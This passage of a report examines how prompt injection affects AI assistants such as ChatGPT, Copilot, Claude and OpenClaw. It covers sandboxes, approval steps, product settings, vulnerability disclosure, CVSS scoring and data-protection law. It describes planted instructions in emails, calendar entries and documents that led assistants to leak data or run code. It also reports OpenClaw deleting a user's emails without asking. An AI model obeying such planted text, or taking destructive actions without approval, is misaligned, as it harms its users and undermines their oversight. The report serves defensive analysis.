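People often want that kind of help, but how much they would lose depends on the task. Costa and colleagues judged that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks required the planner to see outside data before choosing its next step, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. A better planner could therefore restore much of the lost help with email and calendars. It couldn't safely restore a feature such as "pay whatever this document says", because whoever wrote the document would choose the payments.

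### Sandboxes without a network connection

If the supplier attaches a spreadsheet, the assistant might write a program to add up the figures. A sandbox without network access stops that program from sending the figures anywhere, unless the restriction has a gap, as it did in ReLeak's sandbox attack on Copilot.

A working folder gives much less protection when nothing forces the agent to stay inside it. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with six models and found that it resisted only 17% of attempts to reach files outside its working folder. They call these attempts sandbox escapes, but their baseline tests recorded commands that went outside the folder without blocking them. The figure therefore measures how often the agent itself resisted, not how often an attacker could break out of a properly isolated environment.

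### Approval steps and why they fail

An approval step could stop the assistant from sending the bank statement even if every other limit failed, provided the approval request shows the recipient, the message and any attachments. If the assistant only asked for approval to "deal with the supplier's email", the user would see nothing to object to, as happened with Claude's Chrome extension.

Approval also guards against ordinary mistakes. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe a user who asked OpenClaw to organise and archive old emails. OpenClaw deleted many of them without asking, and the user noticed too late to stop it.

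Shan and colleagues added an approval layer to OpenClaw and tried 47 attacks, some planted in files and others typed as direct requests. The layer lets known safe commands through, scores the rest, and asks a person about those it rates as high-risk. OpenClaw stopped 17% to 83% of the attacks without the layer, depending on the model, and 19% to 92% with it. The small improvement at the low end suggests that the layer scored many harmful actions too low to ask a person about them.

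If an assistant asks for approval before every action, people start approving by habit. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains about having to confirm every small update to a set of project notes. The user always approves these requests and wants a way to skip them. This is only one person's account, but the request is reasonable, and it shows how approval can become routine.

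Some products use a model to review actions so that they can ask people for approval less often. These reviewers miss things too. In *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), harmful actions got past the automatic reviewer in all three coding agents that had one.

The best compromise is probably to ask the user for approval rarely, and only before specific actions such as writing to a new address or attaching a financial document. Software outside the model should decide when to ask, since a model that has read the planted instructions may not ask.

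### What the products do now

ChatGPT's default setting for connected apps is "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT carries out actions it rates as low-risk without asking, and may ask about or refuse riskier ones. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a file and changing sharing settings as actions that may need more review. Users with eligible accounts can choose "Always ask", which makes ChatGPT ask before reading data as well as before making changes. Some approval requests also offer "Always allow", so one hurried click can prevent later requests.

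OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business. In Enterprise and Edu, new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, although new workspaces start with some apps already on. For many apps, administrators can let ChatGPT read data but block it from making changes. These approval settings apply to ordinary chats, while people who build Workspace Agents, OpenAI's agents for companies, set separate rules for each agent.

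Lockdown Mode, which is off by default, removes most of the ways ChatGPT can contact the outside world. It therefore comes closest to making it harmless for the assistant to obey an attacker's instructions. OpenAI says most users don't need it. Users of personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In larger organisations' workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI advises administrators to allow an app to make changes only if they are confident that untrusted people can't see the results. Miggo's attack on Gemini demonstrated this risk by leaking meeting details through a calendar event.

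Google Chrome's agent borrows part of CaMeL's design. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. The separation is weaker than CaMeL's because the main planner does read the page. The checker also has little context, so it might approve a reply to the supplier even if the email had asked for something improper.

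Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the second list. The agent must ask the user before it visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The promise is less definite for purchases and messages, where the agent "will try to pause" for the user first.

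*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, cleaning of web addresses and rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. Google can change these rules centrally, without retraining a model. Gavish doesn't publish the rules or mention any way for users to adjust them. Gemini may also leave a suspicious email out of its answer or refuse to answer, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*.

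Microsoft runs the Copilot protections that the ReLeak attacks got around, so customers can't adjust them. Customers can still reduce what an attack could reach by tightening employees' access to files. FIDES might have stopped some of the Copilot leaks, but Costa and colleagues tested it on a benchmark and do not present it as part of Copilot.

**Anthropic.** Claude still asks by default before it sends an email through a connector, though Auto mode can skip the question.

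The versions of OpenClaw that veganmosfet attacked in early 2026 left the sandbox and other important limits up to the owner, even though OpenClaw could do more damage than any other assistant covered here.

### What users and administrators can change

| Setting | Usual state | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Always ask" | "Allow low-risk actions" | Reading or changing connected accounts without the user's consent | The user approves a misleading request |
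| ChatGPT: Lockdown Mode | Off | Most data leaks through live web access | Wrong answers and false notes in memory |
| ChatGPT for organisations: block changes in an app | Depends on the plan and app | Messages, files or events created as the user | Leaks through web browsing |
| Claude: approval before sending email | On, unless Auto mode skips it | Email sent without the user's knowledge | The user approves a harmful email |
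| Grok: tools for changing or sending mail | Off until an administrator enables them | Email sent or altered as the user | Leaks through web browsing |
| Google Calendar: add invitations only from known senders | The user's choice | A stranger's invitation reaching the assistant | Attacks by email or from someone the user knows |
| Comet: block the agent from chosen sites | No sites blocked | Leaks and actions in those accounts | Misuse of other accounts |
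| Claude Desktop: remove extensions that run commands | Not installed | An invitation leading to code on the computer | Misuse of connected accounts |
| OpenClaw: turn on the sandbox | Off in the early 2026 tests | Code running with all the user's privileges | Misuse of accounts and of data inside the sandbox |
| OpenClaw: leave the Gmail feature off | Off | An attack that starts when an email arrives | Attacks through web pages and chat messages |

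Someone who no longer needs a connector should disconnect it. In ChatGPT, choosing a stricter permission doesn't cancel access already granted to Gmail or another service. The user has to disconnect the account, and some services also let users withdraw access from the service's side.

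## Who is responsible for fixing these flaws, and how they are recorded

Users can change the settings in that table, but only the provider can repair Copilot's link filter or change which addresses ChatGPT opens. The security industry has a well-established routine for reporting flaws to providers and recording the fixes. It works best when the cause is a coding mistake, and less well when the model followed a stranger's instructions or the attack used a permission the user had granted.

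### How an ordinary flaw is handled

*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Parameter made a shared ChatGPT conversation run their code in the browser of anyone who opened it. The code could read that person's private chats. The cause was a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed shared content, and the model's behaviour played no part.

The researchers reported the flaw privately on 18 October 2026, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). OpenAI confirmed it three days later, fixed it on 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000. Goyal published the details two days after the fix, when criminals could no longer use them.

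Researchers often set a publication date in advance, because a provider that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have less reason to fix it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) includes a log of the company's exchange with OpenAI. On 10 July 2025, Tenable reminded OpenAI that it would publish in four days. OpenAI replied the next day that it had added protections.

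Many flaws also get a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue run by MITRE. Security staff, scanning software and news reports can then use the same number to refer to the same flaw. Large vendors such as Microsoft assign numbers to flaws in their own products, so the company responsible for a flaw is usually the first to decide whether it gets one.

The severity score normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much damage a successful attack does. The vendor, the researcher and the people who run a government database can answer them differently, which is why some of the flaws described earlier have two scores.

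### What the identifiers and scores leave out

The CVE catalogue gives separate numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix separately. EchoLeak has one number and the ReLeak attacks have three, although all four attacks began with Copilot following instructions in an email. The numbers cover the routes by which data left, each of which Microsoft could close. Copilot's tendency to follow such instructions has no number, so someone who sees four entries marked as fixed could easily conclude that the problem is over.

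CVSS does not measure how often an attack works. Version 3 rates an attack's complexity as either low or high, so an email whose instructions the model always follows can get the same score as one whose instructions it rarely follows. The success rate can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the software around it stays the same.

### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

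The sharpest disagreement about responsibility is over the calendar entry that led Claude to run code on the user's computer. LayerX called this a "trust boundary violation". A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and where software should check it. Claude passed the calendar text unchecked to a tool that runs commands.

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is designed to withstand. It described the feature as a local development tool for which users "explicitly configure and grant permissions". Spokesperson Jennifer Martinez told CSO Online that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing protections. Anthropic advised people to be as careful with these extensions as with any other third-party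 software. Martinez added that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that Anthropic was working on the problem.

The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* gives another reason, attributed to LayerX: Anthropic wanted extensions to work together freely, and a fix would have made Claude less useful. Anthropic doesn't make that argument in its published statements.

Outside analysts disagreed about who was at fault:

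- Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, largely sided with Anthropic. He said that combining actions is what agents are for, and that companies should control which extensions their staff install. He also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.
- Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, blamed the lack of a common standard for what an AI tool may do. Without one, he said, any vendor could produce only its own piecemeal system of rights.
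- Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that such flaws are an unavoidable feature of agents. He saw a young company moving into an area it didn't understand. But his advice was about securing browsers, which would do little for a desktop program.
- Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released Desktop Extensions without one.

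Lambros's argument is the strongest, because it shows that Anthropic knew how to limit the damage. The comparison with third-party software is also weaker than it sounds. A careful user can find out who made each extension, but the danger comes from Claude passing text between them. Anthropic makes the program that connects the extensions, so it is best placed to add a check.

Anthropic is right that users bear some responsibility, since they installed a tool for running commands and let it run without asking permission. Roy Paz of LayerX has called for a "shared responsibility" model, which would set out who secures each part of an AI tool. Cloud companies already publish models like this for their customers. One for Claude Desktop might make users responsible for choosing which tools to install, and Anthropic responsible for limiting what outside content can make those tools do.

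### Why the score ranges from 7.6 to 10

The Claude Desktop flaw has no CVE number, according to BeyondMachines, and its severity score of 10.0 came from the researchers. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had set the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. Geordie AI estimated the score at 7.6 to 8.0.

Three answers account for most of the gap. Under version 3, an attack over the internet that needs no account and gives the attacker full control scores as follows:

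| Does the victim have to act? | Is the attack complex? | Does the harm cross a security boundary? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 10.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 9.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 8.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 7.5 |

The victim had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar, so a score of 10.0 is too high. The complexity rating depends on obstacles that the attacker can't control. Geordie AI lowered the score because the set-up was unusual, but under the CVSS rules since version 3.1, scorers should assume that the vulnerable set-up is in place. On that reading, the attack wasn't complex and the score is 8.8 or 9.6.

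Choosing between those two requires settling the argument between LayerX and Anthropic. The attack crossed a security boundary if the calendar and the command tool are on different sides of one, but not if the user had removed that boundary by granting permission. The score would be high either way, but it would not measure how many people had the vulnerable set-up.

### What OpenClaw counts as a flaw

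One version of OpenClaw's security policy, apparently an earlier one, lists "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope, with no exceptions. Another version excludes them only if they don't get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation follows this narrower rule, under the heading "Not vulnerabilities by design".

Under this rule, a misled model can reveal a flaw by doing something that OpenClaw's software was supposed to prevent, but being misled isn't a flaw in itself. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) records an example from April. OpenClaw had a guard to stop the model from changing the owner's protected settings, but the guard didn't cover several of them, including the sandbox policy and which plugins were on. A model following planted instructions could therefore change those settings if it had access to a tool meant for the owner. The advisory rates the flaw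 medium severity.

The rule is a sensible way for a small project to decide which reports to act on. OpenClaw, which calls itself "a labor of love", has no money to pay for reports and can't retrain the models that other companies supply. But the rule works oddly for a product with few limits. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking, which the documentation calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Because this default sets no boundary, a stranger's email that gets the model to run a command hasn't bypassed one.

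Microsoft, in contrast, had said that Copilot's sandbox allowed no network traffic, so sending data out of it counted as a flaw and received a CVE number. A product whose vendor promises less can therefore have fewer recorded flaws, so CVE counts are a poor way to compare assistants.

OpenClaw's policy also assumes that everyone who can give the agent instructions is trusted. That assumption holds for one person using a private chat, but not for an inbox that anyone can email. In its advice on prompt injection, OpenClaw now recommends sending untrusted mail to a separate agent with tighter restrictions. This would have made the OpenClaw mail case much less serious, but owners have to read the advice and set up the second agent themselves, and the sandbox is still optional.

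### How long the fixes took

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | About five months at most | CVE-2025-32711 |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About seven weeks | None in Radware's accounts |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Almost 12 weeks | None in Radware's accounts |
| ReLeak, sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Four to seven weeks | CVE-2026-78501 |
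| ReLeak, saved file | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks | CVE-2026-124132 |
| ReLeak, image | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | CVE-2026-124115 |

The ReLeak times are ranges because Cato sent Microsoft several reports over about three weeks. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) also dates the ShadowLeak fix to early August. Radware waited about a month for OpenAI to confirm the fix.

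Vendors fixed some conventional bugs much faster. OpenAI fixed the shared-conversation flaw in eight days, and Anthropic changed its Chrome extension 20 days after Koi reported ShadowPrompt. But Microsoft took about five months to fix Reprompt, which was also partly a problem with how Copilot handled links. The severity of a flaw and the difficulty of repairing it probably matter as much as whether the flaw was in the model. xAI hadn't fixed the Grok leak 11 weeks after Adversa reported it.

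A quick fix also helps less if a small change to the attack gets around it. Radware reported ZombieAgent less than two months after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, and ChatGPT could still leak a user's email to a stranger until mid-December.

The difference in CVE numbers is mostly due to company policy. For years, vendors rarely requested numbers for flaws in online services, because customers had nothing to install. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would issue them for critical flaws in its cloud services anyway, and it gave EchoLeak a number and a severity score of 9.3. Radware's accounts of the ChatGPT flaws include neither, so a company that tracks risks by CVE number could have missed those flaws.

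### What users can check after a fix

The owner of an OpenClaw installation can compare its version with those listed in an advisory and run a built-in check for risky settings. Users of ChatGPT and Copilot can't do the equivalent. The provider changes the service on its own servers, and users have to trust that the change works unless outside researchers test it again.

Users can check whether an attack changed something by looking at their sent folder, the sharing settings on their files, unfamiliar calendar events and the notes in the assistant's memory. ChatGPT also lists the conversations a user has shared, and InternetUA advises deleting old ones. None of these checks would reveal a silent leak such as ShadowLeak.

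Providers could help by publishing when a flaw first appeared, when they fixed it, and whether they searched their records for earlier attacks. Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak at least addressed the question of earlier attacks.

Second-hand reports can make it less clear who built an attack and whether it has been used on real victims. TechRadar's headline on ReLeak, for the article *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Cato's researchers built the attacks, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) correctly reports that Cato knows of no real attacks.

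The OECD's incident database has a similar problem. Its entry *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* classifies the Claude Desktop flaw as an incident that "directly led to harm", although LayerX described only a demonstration. A model wrote that classification. The database's hazard category would fit better. Anyone who counts incidents in such a database without reading the entries will overestimate how many people these flaws have harmed.

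### Government guidance and the law

Governments have mostly responded with advice. In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection to explain why a complete fix may never come. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a search box, and a badly written website runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text, so David C advises developers who can't accept the remaining risk to consider whether a language model is suitable.

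This is hard to reconcile with treating prompt injection as out of scope. If developers should expect the model to follow a stranger's instructions sometimes, then limiting the consequences is part of securing the product. OpenClaw's documentation gives users much the same advice, but its default settings don't implement it.

Other agencies have issued warnings about agents in 2026. Zheng and colleagues cite an alert from China's national computer emergency response centre about serious security risks in OpenClaw. They also cite joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and foreign partner agencies, which they say identifies autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026. Such guidance can influence what large organisations buy, but it doesn't oblige vendors to fix anything.

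Data protection law imposes duties, though mainly after a leak. Radware says an attack like ShadowLeak could lead a company to break rules including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that processes data for the organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay.

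These duties depend on somebody noticing the leak. If an assistant sends an employee's email to a stranger from the provider's servers, the employer may never find out, so the 72-hour period may never start. The provider has to tell its customer only if it discovers the breach itself. A researcher's demonstration on a test account normally triggers neither duty, because no real person's data has leaked. Public accounts of EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the Claude Desktop case mention no fine or order from a regulator.
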